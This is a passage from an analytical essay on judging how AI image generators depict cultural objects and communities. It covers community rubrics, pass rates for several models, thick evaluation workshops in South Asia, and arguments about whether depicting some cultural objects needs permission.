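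Making an object recognizable also requires knowing what it could be mistaken for, including other people's objects. The rubric for the snake boat lists boats that it must not resemble: Kerala houseboats, Chinese dragon boats, long-tailed Thai boats and ferries. The rubric for the mridangam lists three other South Asian drums, the tabla, the damaru and the dhol. A folder of reference photographs of snake boats contains no dragon boats, so it doesn't show how far a picture can stray before it depicts the wrong boat. People who have had to explain the difference to strangers know where the confusion usually arises.

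Generators tend to replace a lesser-known object with a better-known one, so they are probably much more likely to turn a request for a snake boat into a dragon boat than the reverse. The rubrics for the cane and the notetaker include a theme about confusion with "more hegemonic objects", meaning objects of the dominant group, here sighted people.

Three of the four Indian objects also have a theme about arrangement in traditional use. It covers whether the drum lies on its side, which pieces the board game uses, and how the rowers sit and dress.

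### Scoring a picture of a guide cane

Suppose a generator produces an image of a slim white aluminum cane, about five feet long. It has a rubber tip, a band of red tape and a hooked black handle like an umbrella's. The image scores as follows on the rubric.

| Criterion | In the imagined picture | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| *A blind person could use it* | | |
| The cane is not deformed | One straight shaft | Yes |
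| The handle is not curved | Hooked handle | No |
| It is a long stick, about 5 feet | About 5 feet | Yes |
| Parts of the body are white | White shaft | Yes |
| It has a tip at the bottom | Rubber tip | Yes |
| *Viewers would not confuse it with a sighted person's object* | | |
| It is not a wooden walking stick | Aluminum | Yes |
| It has no decorative stripes | One band of tape | Yes |

The picture fails because it meets only six of the seven criteria. The red tape, which often signals that the user is both deaf and blind, doesn't affect the result, because participants disagreed about it and the researchers left it out of the criteria.

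A rater comparing this picture with photographs might well give it 4 out of 5, taking off a point for the handle. Blind participants treated the handle as critical. The rubric lists it under function, but a blind person could probably manage with a hook, and participants also mentioned handle shape when they explained how a walking stick differs from a guide cane. The objection to a hooked handle therefore seems to be at least as much about recognition as about use. A curved handle was also the most common fault in the fifty canes the researchers later scored, appearing in 42% of them.

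### Whether users can be wrong about their own objects

A philosophical account of artifacts also supports this view. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) argues that artifacts depend on human beliefs and intentions, so people have privileged knowledge of their own kinds of artifact, which protects them from certain sorts of ignorance and error. By contrast, people who once thought that whales were fish were mistaken, because what a whale is does not depend on what anyone believes.

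A boat is a Chundan Vallam partly because its builders set out to make that kind of boat, with an idea of what it should be like. A marine engineer therefore could not discover that boat builders in Kerala have always been wrong and that a true Chundan Vallam is a flat-bottomed barge. A biologist could make that kind of discovery about an animal, because animals, unlike these boats, can have a hidden nature that people have missed.

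The argument also applies to reference photographs. According to the causal theory of reference, a word like "gold" gets its meaning when people apply it to samples. It then covers everything that shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Thomasson argues that reference to artifacts can't always work in this purely causal way. Reference photographs are samples too. Software can find what fifty photographs of a mridangam have in common, but that might include a stage carpet and a microphone. The people who make and play the drum decide which of the common features belong to it.

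Her fuller account fits the workshops' two standards, functionality and recognizability, quite closely. Makers can intend an artifact to have a certain function, and they can also intend people to regard and treat it in a certain way. Kinds of artifact shared by a whole public depend on public norms of treatment. Functionality corresponds to the intended use, and recognizability to the intended regard. The guide cane combines the two, because it is white so that other people will see that its user is blind, and it loses part of its function if nobody recognizes it. The snake boats also have norms of regard. According to Kerala Tourism's *Darting beauties of backwaters* (2014), each boat represents a village and has the status of a deity.

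Under this argument, people can't be wholly wrong about which features matter to a kind, but they can still be wrong about how the object works or misremember a detail. This privilege also belongs only to the people whose intentions and habits keep the kind in existence. Philosophers disagree about whether those are mainly the makers or also the users and the wider group. A resident of Kerala who has watched the races on television is part of the wider group, but has a weaker claim than a builder.

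The argument also doesn't imply that anyone may decide how others depict the object. Chess players collectively determine what a bishop is, but a painter who includes a chessboard in a still life doesn't need their advice on how to light it. The authority to define a kind of object supports criteria such as the black disc and the gold border, but a preference between two accurate pictures needs the separate argument from a stake.

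### Results for 300 pictures

Johnson and colleagues generated ten new pictures of each object with each of five models, 300 in all. For each object, the researcher who led the work on its rubric checked the pictures by hand. The table shows how many pictures out of ten met every criterion.

| Object | GPT-Image-1 | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flux.1 Dev | All 50 |
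|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Pallanguzhi board | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Kasavu saree | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Mridangam | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Only 44 of the 300 pictures passed, and GPT-Image-1 produced 29 of those. Its failures were also narrower than the other models'. Its rejected drums mostly had decorative patterns on the body, and all of its rejected notetakers had invalid braille. Flux.1 Dev sometimes drew notetakers with no braille or no proper keyboard, and DALL·E 3 sometimes drew laptops instead of notetakers.

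Ten pictures per cell is a small sample. A model that draws an acceptable snake boat a quarter of the time would still fail all ten times in about 6% of such tests, so the zeros show poor performance but don't rule out an occasional success.

The prompts also explain some of the failures. GPT-Image-1 and DALL·E 3 received only the object's name. For the Indian objects, the other three models received long descriptions written by DALL·E 3, some of which contradicted the rubrics. The sample description of the Kasavu saree describes it as "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", but the rubric requires a picture that clearly shows the pleats and drape, so a model that followed the description would have failed. The description of the Pallanguzhi board includes intricate carvings and colorful seeds or shells, but the rubric accepts only cowrie shells or tamarind seeds as playing pieces. The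 low scores of Flux and Stable Diffusion on these objects are therefore partly due to errors in DALL·E 3's descriptions.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between GPT-Image-1 and the rest suggests that scores like these go out of date quickly. Newer work does not apply the same six rubrics, so it gives only indirect evidence of how current models would score. The late-2026 museum study by Jiang and colleagues suggests that generators still have trouble with particular objects. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) describes current systems as liable to show underrepresented cultures inaccurately or stereotypically. It proposes that developers learn an adjustment for each country from pictures and descriptions, and says they can merge several adjustments for a country that has no training data. It also warns that strengthening the adjustments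 may amplify stereotypes or add elements that don't belong, and that a better score for a country doesn't guarantee accuracy for every community in it.

Evaluation with communities has meanwhile spread to other material. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), for example, covers AI-generated multimodal stories in five African communities.

### The all-or-nothing rule

The rule that a picture must meet every criterion affects the results considerably. If a generator meets each of k criteria with probability p, and the failures are independent of one another, then

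pass rate = pᵏ.

If a generator meets each criterion with probability p = 0.9, 59% of its pictures pass a five-item rubric and 35% pass a ten-item one. For 90% to pass the ten-item rubric, it would have to meet each criterion about 99% of the time. The saree has five criteria and the boat has ten, so on this calculation saree pictures would pass more often even if generators met each criterion equally often for both objects.

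Failures in the study were far from independent, though. If they were independent, each object's pass rate would be the product of the published rates for its criteria, but the actual pass rates for five of the six objects are well above that.

| Object | Criteria | Predicted pass rate | Real pass rate | Criterion that fewest pictures met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 7 | 24% | 40% | Handle not curved (58%) |
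| Pallanguzhi board | 8 | 2% | 18% | Cowrie shells or tamarind seeds (18%) |
| Kasavu saree | 5 | 4% | 12% | Pleats and drape visible (24%) |
| Mridangam | 9 | under 0.001% | 10% | Black discs (20%) |
| Braille notetaker | 9 | 1% | 8% | Valid braille (10%) |
| Chundan Vallam | 10 | 0.1% | 0% | Shape of the stern (2%) |

The length of a rubric matters less than the formula implies, because a generator tends to get an object's features right or wrong together. If it has learned what a mridangam looks like, it gets most of the drum right; otherwise it gets nearly all of it wrong.

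The hardest criterion matters more, because the share of pictures that pass can't exceed the share that meet any one criterion. Nine pictures of the Pallanguzhi board had the right playing pieces, and the same nine passed. Only one of the fifty snake boat pictures had an acceptable stern, so that criterion alone ruled out the other 49. The remaining picture failed another criterion, so none passed. Without the stern criterion, between 0 and 19 could have passed, because 19 met the next hardest criterion, which is that the boat must not look like another kind of passenger boat.

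Ranking the objects by the average share of criteria they met would change the ranking. The boats met 68% of their criteria on average and the drums only 27%, although some drums passed and no boats did. But the average is also flawed, because six of the boat's ten criteria concern the rowers, and an empty boat meets all six automatically. On the four criteria about the boat itself, the average is 37%.

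Johnson and colleagues chose the all-or-nothing rule because it is simple and let them compare its results directly with participants' verdicts. The rule suits criteria such as valid braille, because invalid braille is unreadable however good the rest of the notetaker is, and partial credit would hide that. But it is a poor fit for details such as clothing, since a boat whose rowers wear the wrong clothes is still recognizably a snake boat. The Kerala participants were more lenient than their own rubric. A majority of them accepted four of the sixteen boats in the workshop, counting those in need of improvement, while only one passed under the rubric.

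Requiring a few criteria and grading the rest would probably be closer to what participants meant. The facilitators asked them which features mattered most, but the final score does not use their answers.

### Two criteria that look mistaken

The stern criterion may also describe the wrong end of the boat. It requires a straight, pointed tip that angles slightly upward, but Kerala Tourism says the pointed end is the prow, which stands about four feet above the water like a beak. It translates "Chundan Vallam" as "beaked boat" and places the helmsmen at the rear. Kerala Tourism's *A Legacy that Floats* (2015) describes the same arrangement. In Village Square's *Traditional snake boat race in Kerala waters*, a builder's new boat has room for five people at the amaram, or stern.

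The rubric, however, asks for someone standing at the bow or the center, and for rowers who face the stern. All three criteria would make sense if "bow" and "stern" were swapped. The pointed end would be the front, the standing figures would be at the back or in the middle, and the rowers would face forward, as people with paddles usually do. The participants may well have described the boat correctly, and the mistake may have been introduced later. The published results don't show whether the researcher who scored the pictures applied the words as written or what the participants had meant. The 2% for the stern reflects an error in the rubric in the first case and an error by the generators in the second.

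The mridangam rubric appears to contain a plainer error. It requires a black disc on both heads, with the smaller disc on the smaller head. Kumar describes a black patch on the right head only. The left head, which produces the bass notes, normally has none, and players put semolina paste on it when they play. Krishnamurthy, who plays the instrument, and his coauthors Hempe and Cottingham give the same account in *A Modern Take on the Ancient Mridangam* (2007), with a temporary wheat paste on the bass head. An accurate picture that showed both heads would therefore fail two criteria.

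All ten of GPT-Image-1's drums met the requirement for discs. Perhaps the pictures showed only one head of each drum, and the researchers counted the disc on the hidden head as present, as they did with out-of-view features when they scored the workshop pictures. If not, the model drew a disc on each head, and the five drums that passed contain a mistake that the rubric rewarded.

These errors do not show that outsiders should set the standard, because the evidence against the drum rubric comes from Sivaraman and Krishnamurthy, who belong to the tradition themselves. Their evidence shows that five residents who say they are familiar with a drum may not know it as its players do. On Thomasson's argument, the privilege would lie with the people who make and play mridangams, so a rubric needs their approval more than that of residents in general. A few good photographs would probably also have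 exposed both mistakes, which is a reason to use fidelity as a check on what members say.

Players also change their instruments. Sivaraman has developed a fiberglass mridangam, which would fail the criterion that the body must be jackwood. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a design for players who live far from a specialist repairer. It adds nuts and bolts to the traditional straps, and they found that it kept the drum's basic tone. If fiberglass drums become common, players may stop regarding a wooden body as essential, and the rubric would need to change.

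## The view that no single correct picture exists

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving disputed features out of a rubric risks repeating the views of whoever is dominant in a community. People who hold the interpretive view are more interested in the disputed features. They think a picture's meaning depends on the picture, the viewer and the setting in which the viewer sees it, so no fixed list of features can settle whether the picture is appropriate.

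A picture of a woman in a sari with a brass water pot on her hip can mean different things depending on where it appears. In a family album, viewers might take her for somebody's grandmother. On a hotel's website, they might see an unspoiled village, and above a newspaper article about drought, they might see hardship. A rater with a checklist would give the picture the same score in all three places, because the sari and the pot are the same each time.

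### Thick description

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the underlying idea with two boys who each close one eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A thin description covers only the movement, while a thick description explains what the boy is doing, which might be sharing a secret, flirting, making fun of someone else's wink or rehearsing. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), Clifford Geertz made thick description a method for anthropologists, who use it to record both what people do and what it means to them.

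Ryle did not think the thin description was useless. He compared a thick description to a many-layered sandwich whose bottom slice is the thinnest description.

Stuart Hall, a Jamaican-born British cultural theorist, argued that a picture in the media has connotations as well as a literal subject, and that these connotations vary with what viewers already know and believe. He therefore described representation as a contest over which meaning prevails. The contest is unequal, because people with power over newspapers, films and museums can show a group in the same way so often that everyone else comes to expect it. Hall called such a system a "regime of representation".

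### Workshops in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) apply Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description to tests of image generators. They class fidelity benchmarks as thin evaluations. In a thick evaluation, members of a culture explain what a picture means to them and help decide what the evaluation should look for.

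The study had 37 participants, with 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners recruited them and looked for people from minorities, which differ by country. Hindus, for instance, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. Seventeen participants were aged 18 to 24 and only four were over 44. Their youth may have affected how often they found pictures old-fashioned.

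Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures. Participants then viewed their own set alone, before hearing anyone else's opinion, and commented on whether each picture was a good representation of their culture. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation".

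Each workshop lasted about four hours. Participants met in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. They discussed what they wanted from pictures of their culture, tried to improve pictures by rewriting the prompts, and then compared their experiences.

### Five dimensions of a picture

Qadri and colleagues sorted the participants' comments into five dimensions. One of these, incorrectness, applies to things with a single real-world counterpart, such as the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka. Participants could not get a generator to draw the tower with the right form.

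Missingness is the absence of things people expect to see. A Sri Lankan participant noticed that post offices and railway stations never appeared in the pictures. A single street scene can lack a post office without being wrong, so people may notice this fault only when they look at many pictures.

Specificity is whether a picture shows the particular subculture or region it is supposed to show. An Indian participant thought the saris in one picture looked northern, or "mainstream India", and pointed out that a Marathi sari is a little different. She came from Assam, across the country from Maharashtra, where Marathi is spoken, so she was partly an outsider on Marathi saris.

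A picture lacks coherence when its parts don't belong together. One picture of the Sri Lankan new year combined Tamil clothing with lanterns that looked Chinese, though each could have been accurate by itself. Participants also objected to scenes that mixed details from different periods and to behavior that didn't suit the place, such as people boating at a gurdwara (a Sikh place of worship).

A picture's connotation is what it suggests. One participant felt that pictures of Indian women in saris reflected "a typical traditional thinking" about them. Many Indian women do wear saris, and her objection would apply even if the generator had drawn the saris perfectly.

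The Kasavu saree can illustrate all five. Suppose someone asks for a picture of women in Kasavu sarees celebrating Onam, Kerala's harvest festival, and the result has the following faults.

| Dimension | Fault in the imagined picture | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The borders are silver instead of gold | Anyone with a photograph of the saree |
| Missingness | There is no flower carpet, which families lay out for Onam | Someone who has celebrated Onam |
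| Specificity | The loose end comes forward over the right shoulder, as in Gujarat | Someone who knows regional ways of draping |
| Coherence | The women are planting rice in their festival clothes | Someone who knows when people wear the saree |
| Connotation | Everyone is barefoot beside a thatched hut, so Kerala looks poor and old-fashioned | Someone who knows what outsiders assume about Kerala |

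The saree is a slightly awkward case for incorrectness as Qadri and colleagues define it, because there are many Kasavu sarees and only one Lotus Tower. Even so, a silver border is an error that can be shown with a photograph. The hut is not an error of this kind, since some people in Kerala do live in simple houses. Correcting the saree would not change what the picture suggests about the state, but showing the same women in the same sarees at an office party for Onam would.

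As participants moved from incorrectness toward connotation, they relied more on their own experience and found it harder to give reasons. Some could say only "there's a vibe". Qadri and colleagues take this as a sign that people can't always put such knowledge into a rubric.

### The argument about stray cats and electricity poles

In the Pakistani workshop, participants disagreed about how flattering pictures of their cities should be. One asked whether the group wanted AI to "wash away our sins" and leave out the electricity poles. He did not want every picture to be positive, because that would not be accurate. Another worried that demanding too much realism would restrict the generator's artistic abilities.

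They had a similar disagreement about clothes. Some participants thought that pictures of Pakistani women in traditional dress made the country look backward. A woman from Punjab answered that the pictures should represent the culture "as opposed to a small minority of women", although she had said she wears crop tops herself. A man from South Punjab replied that every picture showed the same culture, and that one of the four could show a woman from "a modern society".

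Another participant attributed the disagreement to who was asking. Ambassadors and officials would want the best images of Pakistan, she said, "but we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles.

The disagreement over whether a picture of a Pakistani street should show poles is the best evidence for the interpretive view. Reference photographs wouldn't settle it, because Pakistan has streets with poles and streets without them. A vote wouldn't settle it either, because an ambassador and a resident want the picture for different purposes. The same resident might want the poles in a film about her neighborhood but not on a wedding invitation.

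The suggestion about one picture in four is also useful because a generator that returns several pictures can show several versions of a place, so the group doesn't have to agree on one. But people still have to decide which versions add variety. A participant from Kashmir said that developers in "the First World" add Muslims to make pictures more diverse. Most people in Kashmir are Muslim, so she sees no diversity when a prompt about Kashmiri women produces only women in hijabs. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women as well.

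### The outsider's gaze

Some of the participants' frustration was about who seemed to be looking at them. That complaint goes back to *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which takes its title from Hall. The researchers held focus groups with 36 people, 15 with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and 8 of Bangladesh. About half were academics, and others worked in museums and the arts. The researchers turned the participants' suggestions into 120 prompts for four generators, and each participant reviewed the pictures from four or five prompts.

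The generators drew dusty streets and signs of poverty for the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar". A Pakistani participant had hoped for the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but said they got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". An Indian participant compared the generators' pictures overall to a tourist's photographs. The researchers connect these complaints to Orientalism, the tradition in which European writers and scholars described Asia as backward, exotic and fundamentally unlike Europe.

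The outsider can also be non-European. Bangladeshi participants said that generated saris had Indian patterns and styling, and a prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text, an especially bad mistake because the day honors the Bengali language. Indian participants pointed out that the pictures of India favored the north and the upper castes.

The focus groups are good evidence of how the pictures looked to people who know the region, but weaker evidence of why they looked that way. The participants suspected the training data, but the researchers did not examine it or separate the effects of different words in the prompts. The suspicion is plausible, because tourists' pictures make up a large share of the photo collection that Rege and colleagues mention. The models in the study are also several generations old, though people made similar complaints about Google's Gemini in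 2025.

### Writing down expectations before judging

Those complaints come from Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*. They had planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements, collected from 27 earlier studies and extended in workshops with 34 people. Participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, so the researchers dropped the benchmark and designed a procedure for small groups.

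Evaluators begin by describing themselves and their connection to the culture. The group settles the exact wording of the prompts, and each evaluator writes down what a picture should and should not contain. They generate pictures only after this, at least three for each prompt. They judge every picture against what they wrote, record their emotional reaction, and discuss the results together.

Writing the expectations first probably makes it harder for people to adjust their standard to whatever the generator draws. It also exposes assumptions. The Nigerian researcher on the team expected to see Akwete, a cloth associated with the Igbo, one of Nigeria's many peoples. A picture of a Nigerian in Hausa or Yoruba dress would not match that expectation but would still be accurate. An unmet expectation is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself prove an error.

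The same is true of a vague sense that something is wrong. A Swiss workshop participant found the AI pictures "kind of off" but wondered whether she was biased because she knew a machine had made them. She might have been reacting to a cultural detail she couldn't name, or to the glossy look of AI pictures in general.

Kiden and colleagues tried the procedure with groups from eight countries. Each group had one member of the research team and usually two other people. They generated 312 pictures with Gemini from 13 prompts. Evaluators in five groups said that clothes were too heavily patterned or out of date. The Ugandan group got thatched huts and rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. When the Irish group asked for a birthday party in Ireland, the pictures included leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, which suit St. Patrick's Day more than a birthday.

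The researchers also measured how far the members of each group agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less than chance. The table shows each group's average score over seven questions, on topics such as coherence, stereotypes and satisfaction.

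| Group | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 |
| Ireland | 0.42 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.36 |
| Switzerland | 0.29 |
| Uganda | 0.28 |
| Mexico | 0.19 |
| South Korea | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | −0.06 |

These numbers seem to support the interpretive view, since even people from the same country often disagreed. But groups of three are too small to show much about a country. The two groups that agreed most, the Pakistani and the Irish, consisted of women of similar age, and they might have agreed less if they had included men or people of other ages. The Swiss average is also misleading. All the Swiss evaluators said that every picture contained a stereotype and that none was demeaning, which gave them perfect agreement scores on two questions. Without those questions, their average falls to about 0.01.

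People can also disagree because some of them don't know the answer. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed lederhosen, the leather breeches of Bavaria. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence. The only German speaker in the group recognized the clothes as German and gave it 1. The French speakers had missed a mistake, so the split in scores doesn't show that the picture was right for some evaluators and wrong for others.

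The workshops run by Qadri and colleagues produced a less contentious example. Participants from northern Pakistan said they celebrate Nauroz, the spring new year, with egg-breaking contests in one place and music and sports in another. A participant from Punjab had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. People learned something from the discussion, and both descriptions of the holiday could be true. The argument about electricity poles was different because everyone in the room already knew the poles were there.

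### Whether a picture can still be wrong

Even if an object can be depicted correctly in several ways, many other depictions of it can still be wrong. Similarly, a poem can have ten good English translations, but a translator who confuses "horse" with "house" has still made a mistake.

The researchers who defend the interpretive view accept this, at least for some subjects. In the 2025 study, they say that the form of the Lotus Tower can be right or wrong, and they want thick evaluations to complement thin ones. According to Qadri and colleagues, participants in the 2023 focus groups made a similar distinction. They expected accuracy for subjects with a standard appearance, like the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore, or with essential parts, like the equipment in a cricket match, but not for "a South Asian family", which can look like almost anything.

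The concession probably has to go further than landmarks and cricket bats. Whether people go boating at a particular gurdwara is a question of fact, even though it takes local knowledge to ask it. Whether women in rural Punjab still cover their heads is also a question of fact. A participant from the region said that no one does so now, and a survey could show that she was wrong. Even connotation is partly factual, because researchers can show a picture to viewers in London or Lahore and ask what it suggests to them. Much of the "thick knowledge" described in the workshops is ordinary factual knowledge that few outsiders have.

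A defender of a stronger version of this view could reply that even these facts depend on interpretation, because people decide what counts as a Kasavu saree or a snake boat. That is true, but a convention can still be definite. For example, people drive on a particular side of the road by convention, and a driver can still be on the wrong side.

The facts don't settle which accurate picture to show. Photographs can establish that a street has electricity poles, and interviews can establish that foreigners associate poles with poverty, but neither settles whether to leave the poles out. This claim is narrower than Qadri and colleagues' claim that there is no objective conception of representation to optimize for, but it still covers many cases. A prompt for a street in Lahore doesn't specify poles, cats, the weather or what the women are wearing, so the generator has to fill in such details.

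### Uses for a developer

Four hours of discussion give a developer a transcript that is hard to compare with last year's and even harder to produce for thousands of cultures. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that thick evaluation conflicts with the demand for scale, and they leave it to later work to determine how to build its results into a generator.

Developers can still use some of the findings. They can turn factual complaints into ordinary tests, as with the Lotus Tower. To test for missingness, they could generate a few hundred Sri Lankan street scenes and count the railway stations. Kiden and colleagues' procedure is also partly repeatable, because the same people could apply the same prompts and written expectations to a new model. The researchers found that Gemini often returned suspiciously similar pictures for similar prompts within a short time, perhaps because it was reusing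 stored results. A small sample may therefore make a generator look less varied than it is.

Where several accurate pictures are possible, Kiden and colleagues recommend that the system ask the user for more detail or offer a range of pictures. Participants in their workshops also wanted generators to tell users when they have too little information to draw something, rather than, for example, drawing a chapati when asked for canjeero, a Somali flatbread.

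Another option is to keep judging the picture as a whole but drop the list of features. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with three disability organizations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for little people in the United States. Each had collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen. The Kenyan blind community, for example, wanted the braille display to be depicted correctly. It also wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, because many people assume that educating them is pointless.

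One representative of each organization then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5, without a checklist. The researchers planned on 300 ratings per community and used them to train a separate scoring model, called a Community Scorer, for each. They tested the scorers on new prompts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The results were 0.22 for the blind community, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature group and 0.50 for the American group. In the same order, CLIPScore's results were 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13, and those of the strongest general-purpose measure were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34. The difference between that measure and the Community Scorers was not statistically significant.

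Used as filters, the trained judges let through 20% to 50% of the pictures that the representatives had rated as bad and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. The same model without the training let through at least 95% of the bad pictures. A developer could use such a filter today, but it would still pass many pictures the community dislikes.

The method is consistent with one half of the interpretive view, since nobody has to break a picture into features, but not with the other, since each judge learns one person's ratings. The representatives had consulted their communities at length before they began, so their ratings were not just private opinions. Still, if the Pakistani workshop had sent one person to rate street scenes, the resulting filter would have learned either to keep the electricity poles or to remove them.

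## The view that depiction needs the owners' permission

People who hold the permission view think that outsiders shouldn't make some pictures at all, or at least not without asking, whereas people who argue about electricity poles disagree over which picture to make. If a clan's law lets only certain painters use a design, a stranger who generates a picture of it breaks that law even if the details are right.

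Accurate depiction without permission can even make matters worse. A convincing copy of a visa stamp, for example, is a bigger threat to an immigration office than a clumsy one. Nguyen and Strohl report in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* that the philosopher Elizabeth Coleman compares certain images in Aboriginal paintings to official stamps and coats of arms. Such images can do their job only while authorized people control their use, and she thinks that uncontrolled use endangers the survival of a group already under threat. By her argument, a generator does more damage as it gets better at drawing these images, even though a fidelity benchmark would record the change as an improvement.

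The demand for permission can be very broad. In 1994, the head of the Hopi Tribe and a group of Apache tribes demanded that several American museums end public access to material from their cultures. The demand covered any medium in which the culture might appear "literally, imagined, expressed, parodied or embellished", so it would include a generated picture, whether accurate or not. Other statements are milder. In the Mātaatua Declaration of 1993, 150 delegates from fourteen countries said that Indigenous peoples were willing to offer their knowledge to all humanity, provided the international community protected their right to define and control it.

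### Property and secrecy

People give different reasons why outsiders should ask, and the reasons cover different objects.

One reason to require permission is that a community may own its cultural expressions. Rebecca Tsosie, a law professor on the board of the Native American Rights Fund, wants the law to treat Indigenous cultural expressions as intellectual property that tribal nations own collectively, so that no individual member can give the rights away. Delegates at a 1994 meeting in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia, went further and held that even a community can't sell such resources, because each generation has to keep them for the next. Ownership doesn't have to be limited to sacred things, since a pattern that women wear to market could belong to a community of weavers as much as a ceremonial pattern does.

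Secrecy is a separate reason to require permission. Some designs carry knowledge that only certain people may hold, and an outsider who publishes one reveals it to people who shouldn't have it. This objection doesn't depend on ownership, just as a nurse who posts a patient's diagnosis online betrays a confidence whether or not anybody owns the diagnosis. It doesn't apply to unrestricted things, such as a snake boat that thousands of people watch from the riverbank. Accuracy does the most harm when a design is secret, because a garbled picture of it reveals little.

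### Group intimacy

Nguyen and Strohl focus on cases where neither reason applies. They argue that a group can't own a hairstyle, and that a hairstyle is no secret. Harm would be a good reason not to borrow it, but people often object without being able to show any. They quote Adrienne Keene, a professor of Native American studies, who complained that Native people have to write long rebuttals when headdresses are worn as fashion, though a plain "no" should be enough.

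Nguyen and Strohl compare two requests to explain how a plain "no" could be enough. If someone says "Physical contact gives me hives, so you shouldn't touch me", the request loses its basis if a doctor finds that contact is harmless. "Please don't touch me" needs no such support, because the person's not wanting to be touched is reason enough. They call this second kind of request expressive, and they think many complaints about cultural appropriation are expressive too.

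They still have to explain why a group's wish alone should count for anything, and they start with couples. It is normally wrong to read another couple's love letters, but if the couple publishes them, anyone may read them. Nguyen and his wife have odd pet names for each other and a funny dance for when one of them is sad. The couple decides whether their friends may use the names or do the dance. If the dance were the Electric Slide, they would have no say, because other people were already doing it.

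Large groups can have a similar intimacy, although most of their members never meet. A practice is intimate in this way if it expresses or strengthens the members' sense of belonging together. The Brazilian writer Ana Maria Gonçalves, for example, describes the head wrap as a way for members of the African diaspora to recognize one another without speaking. Dress, hair, food and music often work like this. But few people object when outsiders borrow European traffic circles, Chinese terraced fields or Japanese packaging for vending machines. Nguyen and Strohl think this is because such things don't hold a group together.

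They think these wishes deserve respect because the practices mean a lot to the people who share them, and because controlling the practices is part of how a group runs its own life. The wishes carry more weight when the group has suffered oppression. A Native American tribe's request that outsiders not perform its music counts for more than a request from Christians that a secular choir not sing "A Mighty Fortress Is Our God". Other considerations can still outweigh a group's wishes. In their view, a tourist who takes Communion after the priest has reserved it for Catholics acts wrongly, but a comedian may have good enough reasons to make fun of the Catholic Church.

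Other philosophers dispute parts of this. In *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, Dodd (2021) accepts that group intimacy can give outsiders reasons to hold back, but argues that even a group's settled belief that someone has breached its intimacy can be mistaken. Matthes argues in *Cultural Appropriation and Oppression* that appropriation is wrong because of oppression. Nguyen and Strohl reply with an imaginary group that has neither suffered oppression nor gained from it. Many of its members urgently ask outsiders not to perform the group's ceremonial dance, and no member disagrees. The request seems to deserve at least some weight, though not much against a good reason to perform the dance. They also point out that oppression alone doesn't explain why people object to borrowed hairstyles but not to borrowed farming methods.

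Carnegy-Arbuthnott rejects the intimacy account and returns to ownership. She argues that an oppressed group can own intangible parts of its culture, but that disagreement within groups greatly limits when a member can invoke that ownership. Gutmann (2026), a critic of such complaints, holds that they all depend on collective ownership. The intimacy account is a counterexample, because it allows a request to matter even where nobody owns anything. The choice between the accounts makes little difference for objects that an oppressed people care about, because all of them give outsiders some reason to hold back. It makes more difference for objects like the snake boat, whose villages could claim intimacy more easily than oppression.

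### From wearing an object to picturing it

Most of these arguments concern outsiders who wear, cook or perform something, which is different from making a picture of an object. Nguyen and Strohl set aside the nearest case, in which an artist takes another culture as subject matter, though they think their account would be a promising place to start. Their example is a white American novelist who writes from the point of view of a Black character.

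The war bonnet shows why the difference between depicting an object and using it matters. Traditionally, only highly respected people who have earned the privilege wear one. When the retailer Urban Outfitters sold imitations as accessories, customers could wear a symbol of an honor they hadn't earned. A drawing of a war bonnet in a history textbook doesn't let anyone do that. A generated advertisement in which a model wears one to a music festival is closer to selling imitations, because it promotes the use that people object to.

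A picture can also breach intimacy by letting strangers see a ceremony that a people hold only among themselves, just as reading the love letters is wrong even for someone who will never borrow a phrase. This objection is hard to apply to the snake boat races, which draw large crowds and which Kerala's tourism department advertises. The Kerala residents who judged pictures of the boat objected to the mistakes in them.

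The table shows roughly how far each reason goes.

| Reason for asking | Everyday objects | Restricted objects | Whether the group can say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property in designs | Covered if the design is distinctive | Covered | Usually, though the Santa Cruz delegates ruled out selling |
| Sacred or secret knowledge | Not covered | Covered | As far as the group's own law allows |
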